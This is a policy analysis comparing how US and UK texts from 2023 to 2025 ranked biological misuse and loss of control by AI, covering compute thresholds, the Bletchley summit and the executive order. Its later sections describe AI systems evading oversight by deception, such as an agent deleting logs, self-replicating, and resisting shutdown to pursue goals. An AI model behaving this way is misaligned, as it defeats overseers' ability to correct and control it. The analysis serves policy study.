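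A reader of the order could reasonably conclude that most biological models were exempt. The reporting duty falls on companies that develop "potential dual-use foundation models". A model meets that definition only if it has tens of billions of parameters, was trained on "broad data", and can be used in a wide range of contexts. Many biological models are small and narrow. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that Evo, a DNA model released in early 2024, has 7 billion parameters and so falls below the order's minimum size.

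If a model has to meet the definition as well as exceed the threshold, the rule has a large loophole. A developer training a 7-billion-parameter DNA model would cross the 10²³ threshold after about 2.4 trillion tokens, but would never have to report it, however long training continued, because the model would be too small to meet the definition.

Section 4.2(b) can also be read on its own, since it covers "any model" above the threshold. This reading makes more sense, because the White House is unlikely to have written a special rule for biological models after exempting most of them through a definition a few pages earlier. The word "potential" in section 4.2(a) also gives officials some discretion. The Johns Hopkins centre thought the definition could cover broad biological tools, because a model such as Evo can work with DNA, RNA and proteins and adapt to many tasks.

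The Commerce Department seemed to take the opposite view in its 2024 proposal, which repeated the definition, including the size limit. The department wrote that it intended the reporting rule to apply to dual-use foundation models that also met the rule's technical conditions.

The size limit matters less for the largest models, since xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Evo 2 all have tens of billions of parameters. A company could still have argued that a model trained only on proteins had not learned from "broad data".

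### The proposed rule of September 2024

Commerce gave the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which surveys industries that matter to national defence. On 26 January 2024 the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing large models. On 11 September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Anyone in the United States who planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations in the next six months would have to notify the bureau each quarter, then answer its questions within 30 days. Officials thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the limits for models and computing clusters at the time.

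The draft regulation contains no biological threshold. Officials mentioned the threshold only in the notes, where they wrote that biological models above 10²³ "will be addressed in a separate survey", without giving a date or a reason. One possible reason is that university laboratories build many biological models. The bureau certified that its rule would affect only well-resourced technology companies and would not burden small organisations. Certifying this would have been harder if the rule had also covered those laboratories.

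CSET had expected the lower threshold to bring biological models more oversight than general models. They got less in the proposed rule because Commerce dealt with chatbots first. Trump revoked the executive order four months later, before Commerce had finalized the rule.

Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI, supported the rule but wanted officials to define "primarily". Its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* compares a model whose training data is 60 percent biological with one whose data is 40 percent biological. If the second model's dataset is twice as large, it contains a third more biological data, yet only the first model counts as primarily biological. Encode Justice suggested either a fixed percentage or a limit on the total amount of biological data, and admitted that both had flaws. A limit on the total would cover the second model, but it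 would go out of date as developers learned to do more with less data.

Epoch AI had found the same gap and gave a more extreme example. A general model that uses 10²⁵ operations is typically trained on about ten trillion tokens. Its developer could include every known protein sequence, and biology would still make up only about a seventh of the data. The developer would not have to report the model, even though it used a hundred times the biological threshold, because it used only a tenth of the general one. Galactica, a language model from 2022 with 120 billion parameters, was already close to this example. It used more than 10²³ operations, and its training data included large protein and gene databases but was mostly text.

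### Is compute a good measure of biological danger?

*Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), written for EBRC, the consortium of engineering biologists, calls compute thresholds "a poor proxy for risk", mainly because a specialised model can be very capable after relatively little training. Epoch AI's figures support this objection, since the leading specialised protein models use about a tenth of the compute of the leading protein language models. The specialised group includes AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A compute threshold catches broad models first and may never reach the specialised tools.

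Compute also doesn't measure what a model has learned. Two developers could each use 10²³ operations, one to train on plant proteins and the other on the genomes of human viruses, and the order's requirements would be the same for both. The choice of data matters a lot because viruses are a small part of most collections. They account for about 2 percent of the sequences in UniProtKB, one of the main protein databases.

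Someone can also add a dangerous ability later with very little compute. For safety reasons, Evo's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) out of its training data. Less than a month after they released the model, someone had trained it further on the outer shells of adeno-associated virus, which infects humans. Scientists use this virus to deliver gene therapy, so the work was not sinister, but it showed how easily others could undo the exclusion. The largest training run may therefore produce a fairly safe model that somebody else makes risky with a much smaller run.

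Other critics thought the thresholds would catch too much. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* quotes the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, who asked what would happen if 10²⁶ was the size of model needed to cure cancer. His worry would be fair if developers had needed a licence, but it is a weak objection to Biden's rule, which did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model.

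The case for compute is mostly practical. A developer can estimate it before training begins, but nobody can test what a model can do until it exists. Compute is also hard to dispute, because it depends on counting rather than on an expert's judgement of danger. The people who wrote such rules told reporters that the rules were an imperfect starting point. Encode Justice called compute probably the best proxy available, wanted officials to review the thresholds twice a year, and hoped the thresholds would be replaced as soon as there was something better.

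Compute is therefore a bad way to decide which models are dangerous, but the order used it only to decide which developers should answer some questions, which is reasonable. The order's larger weakness was the phrase "biological sequence data". RFdiffusion, a leading tool for designing new proteins, works with their three-dimensional structures, so its developers could have argued that the lower threshold did not apply to them.

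### Controlling data or capability instead

Proposals to add other tests began while the order was still in force. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) recommended overseeing models trained on biological sequences or structures with very large amounts of compute, and models that used less compute but especially sensitive data. It gave 10²⁶ as an example of "very large", a thousand times the order's threshold for biological models. By that standard, ESM3 and Evo 2 would be exempt unless their data was especially sensitive.

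In October 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, asked scientists and companies how to assess chemical and biological models. NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) describes these models by what they can analyse, predict or generate, without mentioning their size, so the description would include the drug-design model that the order missed. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024) kept 10²³ as one of three triggers, alongside highly sensitive training data and a developer's own claim that a model had a worrying ability. Using all three is better than using compute alone because they would also cover a small model trained on data about dangerous viruses.

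By 2025 the order was no longer in force, and Rivera wanted the government to start from what models could do. He asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, to work with outside experts on a list of dangerous capabilities and on thresholds for extra review. He also proposed that the White House define a narrow category of computational pathogen research, which officials would review before funding it and again before anyone released the resulting model. He favoured keeping data in central collections, with tighter access to the riskiest material. He thought it was too early to restrict access to the models themselves, because nobody had clearly described the threat and university groups could not afford to run the controls.

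Later experience suggests that controlling training data helps less than its supporters hoped, at least when developers publish their models. Evo 2's creators excluded viruses known to infect humans, but Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers trained the model further on 110 such viruses, after which it had a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. ESM3's developers also removed sensitive sequences, but testers who gave the model fragments of known hazardous proteins could often get it to reconstruct the rest. Keeping dangerous data away from the public might work better than leaving it out of one model, but much of it is already public.

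The models have also become more capable. Scientists used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for phages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the genomes worked in the laboratory. Nobody has published a case of AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in tests. Such a pathogen would also have to spread between people, cause disease and evade the immune system, and a new sequence may do none of these things.

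Chan and colleagues want rules based on capability thresholds, with duties for developers, DNA suppliers and laboratories in proportion to the risk. Before releasing a model, its developer would test whether it can generate hazardous sequences, predict how severe a disease will be or get a design past DNA screening. It would then repeat the tests after deliberately training the model to misbehave. These tests measure the danger much more directly than counting operations does, but they are not yet good enough to base a legal rule on. A model can pass some of them by using simple features such as the length of a sequence or its mix of letters, and a high score on a computer does not show that a design would work in a living cell.

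## How did the UK rank biological misuse before and at Bletchley?

Britain had no counterpart to Biden's compute thresholds, because its government was not writing new rules for AI developers. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, called his refusal to rush into regulation "a point of principle". The order in which British officials listed the dangers of AI therefore had no direct legal effect, but it influenced what a new government research team studied, what ministers and company heads discussed at Bletchley Park, and what the public heard.

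### The taskforce and its contractors

Officials had mentioned biosecurity once, in passing, in the March white paper. The statement that followed Sunak's meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May did not mention it. Sunak and the executives discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). National security can include biological weapons, and Anthropic was already studying them, so somebody may have raised the subject privately.

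The company heads also agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new unit with an initial £100 million of public money. Ministers modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's coronavirus vaccines. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* gave the unit two aims, researching safety and making the most of the technology. On 7 September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. They told Parliament in a statement that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating systems that could endanger public safety and global security.

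Hogarth, a technology investor, wrote the first progress report, which the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published the same day. He gave two examples of how better AI could add to risk. A system that approached human ability at writing software could increase cyber threats, and one that got better at modelling biology "could escalate biosecurity threats". He repeated both examples, in the same order, in the second report, which the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published on 30 October. He gave no evidence for either example in the reports, so they are best read as illustrations of what the team was looking for.

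Three of the taskforce's first seven advisers were national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. The others were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano; Matt Clifford, an investor helping to organise the summit; and a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. None of the advisers specialised in biological weapons, so the taskforce turned to outside organisations, including RAND, where Christopher Mouton's team was studying whether chatbots could help people plan a biological attack.

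In October the government announced contracts with three more companies (reprinted in Dean, 2023, *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks*). Gryphon Scientific, which had tested Anthropic's models, would study whether chatbots could "drive rapid progress in the life sciences", a phrase that could describe a benefit or a danger. Faculty, a British AI company, would try to find out how much a chatbot could help "a novice bad actor", and how later models might increase the risk. The announcement does not limit Faculty's work to biology, but the warnings about biology in 2023 lacked this kind of measurement.

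Biology was one of several subjects the taskforce covered. By the end of October it had 11 partners, including Trail of Bits for cybersecurity, ARC Evals for tests of whether a model can copy itself, and Apollo Research for deceptive behaviour. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led an AI ethics team at Twitter, joined to work on social harms. Sunak then made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, according to its *Fourth progress report*.

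### Two subjects for the summit

Officials set out the summit's agenda in September, in the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*. They began with a very broad definition of AI safety, as the prevention of harm of any kind (physical, psychological or economic) to anyone from a single person to the whole world. Then they chose two categories of risk to concentrate on:

1. **Misuse**, for example where AI helps someone with "biological or cyber-attacks", the development of dangerous technologies, or interference with critical systems.
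2. **Loss of control** over advanced systems that people would want to share their values and intentions.

Officials listed biology as the first example in the first category, misuse, but did not say that misuse was worse than loss of control or that biological attacks were worse than cyber attacks. They wanted to combat misuse by "non-state actors". That fits Dario Amodei's warning about amateurs but leaves out Jason Matheny's about hostile governments. Officials were unlikely to discuss other governments' weapons programmes at a summit that included China.

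Officials left misinformation, bias and the automation of jobs off the list for two reasons. They wrote that only a small set of harms was most likely to come from the most advanced models, and that those harms needed an urgent international conversation. They also said that other forums were already working on the rest, including the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process, and that Britain was dealing with the same problems at home through its white paper. They added that they did not mean to minimise the risks they left out.

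This was a sensible way to plan a two-day meeting of about 100 people, but a weaker basis for deciding which problems needed more attention. Officials did not show that the other forums were making progress, and the white paper they pointed to had proposed no new law at first. They also conceded that the most advanced models could cause misinformation, bias and mass automation. Biological weapons also had their own international forum, under a treaty that has banned them since 1975, though the treaty has no inspectors and was not designed to address chatbots.

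### Objections to the agenda

More than 100 organisations, including trade unions and human rights groups, wrote to Sunak on 30 October. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) summarised their complaint that the government had marginalised the workers and communities AI affected most. The signatories objected, in a passage quoted by UNI Global Union, that the summit focused on remote dangers from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wrote that AI was already harming millions of people. Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress cited AI systems that decide who gets hired and fired.

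Some Conservatives agreed. In *The AI Safety Summit was undermined by sci-fi catastrophism*, Kuszynski (2023) cited RAND's early findings and Amodei's forecast about bioweapons. She argued that such threats drew attention away from unemployment and inequality, and quoted a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could put 300 million full-time jobs at risk in Europe and the United States. Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the Commons science committee, told PoliticsHome that global risks should not distract ministers from bias and misinformation at home. He wanted the government to publish an analysis of where existing regulation fell short.

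A few days before the letter arrived, the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023) repeated that the summit would focus on misuse, such as cyber attacks and the design of bioweapons, and on loss of control. It also added a third subject, promising discussions of election disruption, bias, crime and online safety. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told PoliticsHome that an originally "pretty narrowly defined" summit had widened slightly. One of the eight roundtables on the first day was about society, and the taskforce included societal harm in its demonstrations. The government's added topics still did not include job losses, so the change offered little to the unions that then signed the letter.

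On 26 October, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute was "relieved" that the government's new papers gave more attention to known, near-term social risks (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*). After the summit, he called its outcome more like "a step in the wrong direction" (University of Oxford, *Oxford AI experts comment on outcomes of UK AI Safety Summit*, 2023). He complained that governments had defined safety narrowly around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism, even though researchers had spent a decade developing remedies for the harms of existing systems.

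The critics were right that the harms they listed were already happening and that ministers had remedies available, but they were less fair in treating the whole agenda as remote. Criminals were already using AI in cyber attacks, and a chatbot does not have to be superhuman to give a terrorist useful advice. Nicole Wheeler, a computer scientist at the University of Birmingham who had written about AI and biological attacks, told the Science Media Centre that the risks in the government's papers were not "over-hyped". She argued that it was too dangerous to wait for evidence of harm, especially from open models.

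### Three papers with three rankings

The government published the three papers on 25 October, a week before the summit. None of them was government policy. The main discussion paper and Annex A both carried disclaimers, and Annex B assessed threats without recommending responses.

The UK government's main paper covered societal harms first, then misuse, then loss of control. The first of the three parts of the misuse chapter is about "dual use science", meaning research that can serve good or bad ends. Officials wrote that models could already explain how to acquire biological and chemical materials and help to design and troubleshoot experiments. Models connected to laboratory robots could run some experiments directly. Models could also make specialised biological design tools easier to use. Officials thought AI posed particular risks where the supply chains for biological and chemical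 materials already had weaknesses.

They also reported that experts disagreed about how much AI would add to the danger, and judged its effect so far to be limited. They were firmer about cyber attacks, which the chapter covered second despite the stronger evidence. They wrote that frontier AI was likely to make existing cyber risks significantly worse, and that criminals were already using AI to impersonate people and steal login details.

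That order is weak evidence of how officials ranked the risks. They opened the same chapter with a sentence that listed cyber attacks first, disinformation second and biological or chemical weapons last, and they said they were covering only a few important risks. The one "overarching risk" they singled out, in the introduction, was that people might lose trust in AI and so miss its benefits.

Annex B came closest to a real ranking. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* drew on intelligence assessments as well as research and expert advice, and looked about 18 months ahead. Officials sorted the risks into three overlapping groups:

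- **Digital risks**, such as hacking and fraud, which they judged both the most likely and the most harmful up to 2025.
- **Risks to politics and society**, such as the manipulation of voters, which they expected to become as significant as the digital ones.
- **Physical risks**, which they thought would probably rise as companies built AI into infrastructure and other physical systems.

Officials then described six of the most significant risks. The last was "weapon instruction", meaning that violent groups or individuals could use AI to gather knowledge for physical attacks, including attacks with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Officials did not say that the list was in order of importance, so last place is weak evidence by itself, and they would not have included a risk they considered minor. Their explicit judgement that digital risks would do the most harm is much better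 evidence of how they saw biological misuse.

Officials said they were less worried about physical attacks in the short term because an attacker would still need components, manufacturing equipment and practical skill. They wrote that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" hold back the use of AI in sophisticated attacks up to 2025. The annex defines "almost certainly" as a probability of 95 to 100 percent. They gave no probability for a biological attack, but warned that the barriers had been falling and that AI could speed up the fall.

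This forecast is compatible with Amodei's, despite seeming to contradict it, because the two cover different periods. The annex looked eighteen months ahead from October 2023, to spring 2025, while Amodei's "two to three years" began in July 2023. Officials also saw a 40 to 50 percent chance that AI would speed up development of biotechnology and some other technologies by 2025, and expected most of the added risk to come later. Someone could have accepted both forecasts and worried about cyber attacks first and biological weapons second. The annex was largely right about the period it covered, since no large-scale biological attack using AI is publicly known.

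Officials excluded military uses of AI from Annex B, so it contains little about governments that might want to design new pathogens. It gives no estimate of Matheny's scenario.

For *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), the UK Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts and wrote five scenarios for 2030, which it presented as plausible futures and not as predictions. Biological weapons appear in only one. In that scenario, open-source developers combine several AI systems into highly capable agents in the late 2020s and release them with few safeguards. Cyber attacks on infrastructure become more frequent and severe, and in 2030 the intelligence services begin to learn of terrorist groups trying to develop bioweapons with these tools.

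Even there, the attempt comes late and nobody has yet succeeded. In the other scenarios the main problems are unemployment, a flood of fraud and fake content, a system so capable that nobody can test it properly, and AI that disappoints its investors. The scientists also warned that concentrating on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones would be inefficient. They thought work on present harms would prepare governments for some of the later ones. Amodei had made a similar argument about practice to the Senate, but he wanted governments to practise on biology, while the British scientists were thinking of problems such as disinformation, fraud and biased decisions.

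### How Sunak and the newspapers reordered the risks

In a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak said that the government had taken the "highly unusual step" of publishing its analysis, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies, and that the papers gave a stark warning. He then listed the dangers. The table shows their order in his speech and in two of the papers.

| | Main paper | Annex B | Sunak's speech |
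|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Societal harms | Cyber attacks | Chemical or biological weapons |
| 2 | Biological or chemical weapons | New weak points in systems that use AI | Terrorism |
| 3 | Cyber attacks | Loss of trust in information | Cyber attacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse |
| 4 | Disinformation | Political influence | Loss of control |
| 5 | Loss of control | Insecure use of AI | |
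| 6 | | Weapon instruction | |

In the assessment that drew on the intelligence agencies' work, officials had ranked digital risks highest for both likelihood and impact. Sunak moved those risks to third place, so a listener would have assumed that the agencies had put weapons first. He left out the point about supply chains. He also gave no dates, so his audience could not tell that the assessment stopped at 2025.

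The prime minister chose to list biological and chemical weapons first, which gave them more prominence than any of the three papers had. What he said about them was accurate, since officials had written that AI could make them easier to build, and a prime minister may reasonably start with a danger that could kill a great many people. But his list didn't follow severity, because he put loss of control last and called it the most extreme case. It didn't follow likelihood either, because fraud was already common and came after weapons.

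Several reporters listed the risks in the same order as Sunak. *UK's Sunak says only governments can tackle AI risks* (Sandle, 2023), a Reuters story, began with chemical or biological weapons and ended the same sentence with AI escaping human control. *Rishi Sunak seeks 'peace of mind' about AI dangers* (Stickings, 2023) listed these weapons first, then terrorism, child abuse and out-of-control machines. The Daily Express also led with weapons, but its headline, *Get AI wrong and it could be used to build chemical weapons* (Spyro, 2023), named only chemical ones.

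Other reports led with the end of the list. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) opened with the May extinction statement, which Sunak had quoted, and covered weapons afterwards. In the Spectator's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, Heale (2023) suggested the nickname "Dr Doom" and led with superintelligence and the loss of control, although Sunak had told his audience that this was not something to lose sleep over. None of these five reports led with hacking or fraud, the kind of harm that officials expected to be worst.

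### What the governments agreed at Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November. According to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they saw substantial risks from intentional misuse of the most capable models and from unintended control problems. They were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". In the same sentence, they raised concern about AI amplifying other risks, such as disinformation.

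Cybersecurity and biotechnology are the only two domains the governments singled out in this way. They named cybersecurity first, and the words "such as" mean that the two are examples. The governments wrote "biotechnology", and the words "weapon" and "terrorism" do not appear anywhere in the Declaration. "Such risks" includes problems of control as well as misuse. On a literal reading, the governments were worried about an AI system that does something dangerous in a laboratory by mistake as well as about a terrorist who asks a chatbot for help.

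The Declaration does not mention chemical or nuclear weapons. This is odd, because Sunak had paired chemical and biological weapons a week earlier, and they also appear together in the main paper, in Annex B and in the summary of the summit's roundtable on misuse. Biden's order, issued two days before the Declaration, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The governments did not explain the difference. Nearly 30 governments, including the United States, China, India and other nuclear powers, may have found "biotechnology", a general word for a peaceful industry, easier to accept than a list of weapons. Or the drafters may simply have wanted two short examples.

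The Declaration's definition of frontier AI extends beyond chatbots to "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm, which could include the specialised biological models that Biden's lower threshold was meant to cover. In the main paper, officials had set aside narrow systems such as AlphaFold, apart from a short passage on how chatbots might be used with them. The wider definition suited biology better. Wheeler had told the Science Media Centre the week before that models built for specific biological tasks currently posed more risk than general ones, though she expected this to change as developers combined the two.

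The text also includes the critics' concerns, and they appear before biology. In the third paragraph, the governments mentioned fairness, privacy, bias and human rights, called all of these issues "critically important", and welcomed other forums' work on them. British officials had proposed the same division of labour in September, in cooler language.

The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies and safety tests in their own countries, and meet again, but they promised nothing specific to biology. The Declaration contains nothing like the tasks and deadlines that Biden had just given American agencies, so its special concern about biotechnology created a subject for research and later summits but did not create any new obstacle for an attacker.

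### The roundtable on misuse

On the first day the delegates split into eight roundtables. The first, chaired by Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, was about misuse, including risks to biosecurity and cybersecurity. According to the UK government's summary, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the group found that GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people to carry out attacks, and gave cyber attacks and the design of biological or chemical weapons as examples.

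This was firmer than the main paper, in which officials had been unsure whether such models added anything to a web search. The group may have seen results that the public had not, since the taskforce had planned to bring its contractors' findings to the summit. Or the difference may come from the wording of the sentence, which makes one claim about several kinds of attack. That claim was well supported for cyber attacks, where criminals were already using AI, and could have been true of the attacks as a whole without being true of biological ones. The summary gives no evidence that would show which explanation is right.

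The claim about "designing" is also limited. The group did not conclude that a chatbot made it easier to produce or release a biological agent, the steps where Annex B placed the main obstacles.

The group also expected the risks to grow as models became more accurate and more widely available. It thought company safeguards were a start but that governments needed to act too, above all on testing. In the second roundtable, on unpredictable advances, delegates pointed out that nobody can withdraw an open model after its release, and saw this as a particular worry for misuse. They wanted more discussion of how to weigh that danger against the benefits of openness.

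Hogarth was more cautious than Champagne's group. He told delegates that "no one in this room knows, for sure" whether the next increases in computing power would lead to new abilities or harms, Computer Weekly reported. He added that views in the room varied widely on how certain and how severe the risks were.

### Kamala Harris's other meaning of "existential"

While the roundtables were meeting, the American vice president was at the US embassy in London, 50 miles away. The first dangers Harris (2023) described in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* were cyber attacks on a new scale and "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions". She said these are often called the existential threats of AI because they could endanger humanity's existence, and she agreed that they demanded global action.

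She then argued that the word "existential" should also cover some harms that were already happening, because they felt existential to the people who suffered them. Her examples were an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and a young father in prison because a biased facial recognition system picked him out. She added that a flood of AI-made falsehoods could be existential for democracy. She concluded that a definition of AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity to threats to individuals.

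Her conclusion is easier to defend than her argument for it. Wrongful imprisonment is a serious harm that a government should prevent, whether or not anyone calls it existential. Using the same word for a ruined life and for human extinction hides a difference that matters for policy, because a wrongful conviction, unlike extinction, can be overturned on appeal. Her first use of the word was also loose, since a weapon that kills millions would be a catastrophe but would not end humanity.

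British officials had already accepted much of Harris's definition of AI safety. In September they had written that it included harms to individuals, including psychological and economic ones. They disagreed with her about what a summit should focus on. At Bletchley, delegates to the roundtable on society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, used the word "existential" as Harris did, describing known AI risks as an existential threat to democracy, human rights and equality.

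Reporters mostly took Harris's remarks as a challenge to the summit. The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’* opened with her view that safety had to go beyond fears of cyber attacks and bioweapons. Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI risks* (2023) began with her call to protect the public and democracy, and first mentioned bioweapons in its third paragraph. But she wanted governments to add other harms to the list, not to worry less about biology, and she had herself named bioweapons second, after cyber attacks.

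## Where did loss of control appear, and how prominently?

British officials gave loss of control far more space than American officials did in 2023. In the July commitments and Biden's executive order, 31 words deal directly with it, compared with about 1,150 on biological and related weapons. In the three British papers and the Bletchley Declaration, about 2,100 words deal with loss of control and fewer than 500 with biology. But the British hedged much more, and only the American order created a legal duty connected with loss of control.

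### Six texts on four measures

The table compares where each subject comes in the texts, how many words it gets, how much the writers hedged, and whether the text required anyone to act on it. The word counts cover the main passages, including bullet points but not headings, footnotes or passing mentions elsewhere. For the order, those passages are the definition in section 3(k), the interim reporting rule in section 4.2 and all of section 4.4. Figures above 100 are hand counts and could be wrong by a few percent. "Biology" includes the chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons that officials often discussed in the same passage.

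| Text | Subject | Position | Words | Hedging | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Biology | First of five test topics | 24 | None | Voluntary promise to test |
| | Control | Fourth of five | 11 | None | Voluntary promise to test |
| Executive Order 14110 | Biology | First of three dangers, first of four test subjects, and a section of its own | About 1,130 | Very little | Companies report tests; agencies have six tasks |
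| | Control | Third of three dangers, fourth of four test subjects | 20 | Very little | Companies report tests for self-replication |
| UK main paper | Biology | First part of the second of three chapters on risk | About 390 | Notes expert disagreement once | None |
| | Control | Third of three chapters on risk | About 1,210 | Notes dispute or scepticism seven times | None |
| UK Annex A | Biology | One clause in one of five scenarios | 18 | A scenario, not a prediction | None |
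| | Control | A section on existential risk, after the scenarios | About 890 | "Insufficient evidence to rule out" | None |
| UK Annex B | Biology | Last of six risks | 65 | Other barriers will persist | None |
| | Control | Absent | 0 | | None |
| Bletchley Declaration | Biology | Second of two domains of special concern | 1 | "Especially concerned" | None |
| | Control | Second of two sources of risk | 13 | "May arise" | None |

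The length of a passage is only a rough guide to its importance. Biden wrote at length about biology because he was giving six tasks to several agencies, with deadlines. Loss of control took British officials longer to explain because it was an unfamiliar idea, while readers already knew what a biological weapon was. The duties a government assigned are a better guide to what it meant to act on, and by that measure biology was well ahead.

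### Self-replication in the July commitments

The fourth topic on the White House's list for red-teaming was "the capacity for models to make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'". To copy itself without help, a model would have to access the file that holds its weights, rent or hack other computers, and set everything up there. Testers can test a model on each step separately, so a company could check for this danger in 2023 even though no model could yet complete the whole process.

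In the introduction to the White House text, officials named biological, cybersecurity and societal risks as the ones to assess, and did not mention self-replication. The words "alignment" and "human control" do not appear in the text. The companies did not promise to test what a model would do unprompted, or whether it would mislead its testers.

Two other promises had some bearing on control. The third topic for red-teaming was how systems behave when they connect to tools and to each other, "including the capacity to control physical systems". The companies also promised more research on interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its decisions. Good interpretability tools might reveal a goal that a model's answers do not show.

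### Deception in the executive order

The third example of a dangerous ability in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model is "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A simple case would be an agent that deletes part of a log to hide its actions from engineers.

This wording does not cover every kind of loss of control. It excludes a system that copies itself to other computers without fooling anyone, though such a system might fit the order's second example, about cyber attacks. It also excludes a gradual loss of control in which people openly hand over decisions to save money. The White House did not say who does the evading, so the phrase could include a person who uses a model to hide something from a regulator. However, the three dangers were only examples, and officials could have added others.

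The last subject on the interim list of test results that companies had to report was "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". The list did not include deception, the kind of control problem Biden had defined. A company that tried to get its model to copy itself had to tell the government what happened, but it did not have to report tests of whether the model lied to its overseers, unless the lying came up in one of the listed tests.

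Even so, the duty to report on self-replication went further than anything in the British texts. It had the same gap as the duty on biology, since a company that ran no tests had nothing to report. But tests for self-replication existed, as Amodei had told the Senate, so the government could expect some results.

Biden's order has no section on loss of control comparable to section 4.4 on CBRN weapons. It asked the National Academies to study biosecurity but not misalignment, and it did not tell any agency to develop standards for shutting systems down. The minimum list of threats that the Department of Energy's testing tools had to cover also omitted deception and self-replication.

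Some of the order's general provisions would still have helped with loss of control. Its definition of red-teaming includes a search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", which is broad enough to cover a model with its own goals. Companies also had to report their plans for training very large models and their measures for protecting the weights. These requirements weren't limited to a particular danger, and a government worried about loss of control would want both kinds of information.

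### The argument in the British discussion paper

The UK government made loss of control one of three risk headings in its main paper, alongside societal harms and misuse. The section is about three times as long as the one on biological and chemical weapons and contains the fullest argument about loss of control in any of these texts. Officials described two ways it could happen. People could hand over decisions to AI systems, or the systems could seek influence for themselves.

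Officials began their account of the first route, a gradual loss of control, with harms that had already occurred. Recommendation algorithms had increased the consumption of extremist content, and medical algorithms had misdiagnosed American patients and recommended the wrong prescriptions, yet organisations kept using such systems. In surveys, many users overestimated how reliable generative AI was. Officials compared the gradual loss of control to climate change, which many people can see happening but cannot stop.

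The examples show that organisations will tolerate faulty systems, but they are weaker evidence that people could lose control permanently, because a hospital can stop using a bad algorithm. Officials also used "misaligned" very broadly, since a wrong diagnosis may be an ordinary mistake by a system with no goal of its own. Elsewhere they wrote that discrimination by a biased model can be seen as a kind of alignment problem too. This broad usage connected the fear about the future to harms people already recognised, but made the central claim harder to test.

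For the second route, a system would need both the disposition to reduce human control and the capability to succeed. Among people who might supply the disposition on purpose, officials had in mind terrorists and those who believe that advanced AI is humanity's natural successor. The system could also acquire the disposition by accident, and here officials reasoned in steps:

1. Nobody knows how to make sure that an advanced system has only the goals its developers intended.
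2. Researchers have already seen many systems pursue unintended goals in the laboratory.
3. Many possible goals are easier to achieve if people have less control.
4. A system that consistently acts to advance its goals may therefore try to reduce human control, though nobody told it to.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. An agent cannot finish a task after someone switches it off, so avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task, harmless or not. The fourth step is less certain, because a future system might have odd goals without pursuing them consistently, or might value staying under human control. Officials wrote only that such systems "may" behave this way.

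Officials supported the first step in a separate chapter on technical problems. Developers cannot write a complex goal into code, so they train a model to score well on measures drawn from people's preferences. A model can learn to score well without learning what people wanted, and officials warned that the method might not work for much more advanced systems. Developers also could not inspect a model to check what it had learned, because researchers could explain only a small fraction of the behaviour of models far smaller than those in use.

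The evidence on capability was mostly about influencing people. One user of a companion chatbot said they were "happily retired from human relationships". Language models tended to agree with users' stated views, and larger models did so more. Models could also keep up a consistent lie in simple games. In an online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a slanted chatbot, and their own opinions moved towards its slant. Officials also pointed to hacking, which could give a system money and computers, and to early work on self-replication.

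These findings show that chatbots could affect what people think, which is a much weaker ability than stopping engineers from shutting a system down. Officials acknowledged that the capabilities of the time were not enough to pose significant risks.

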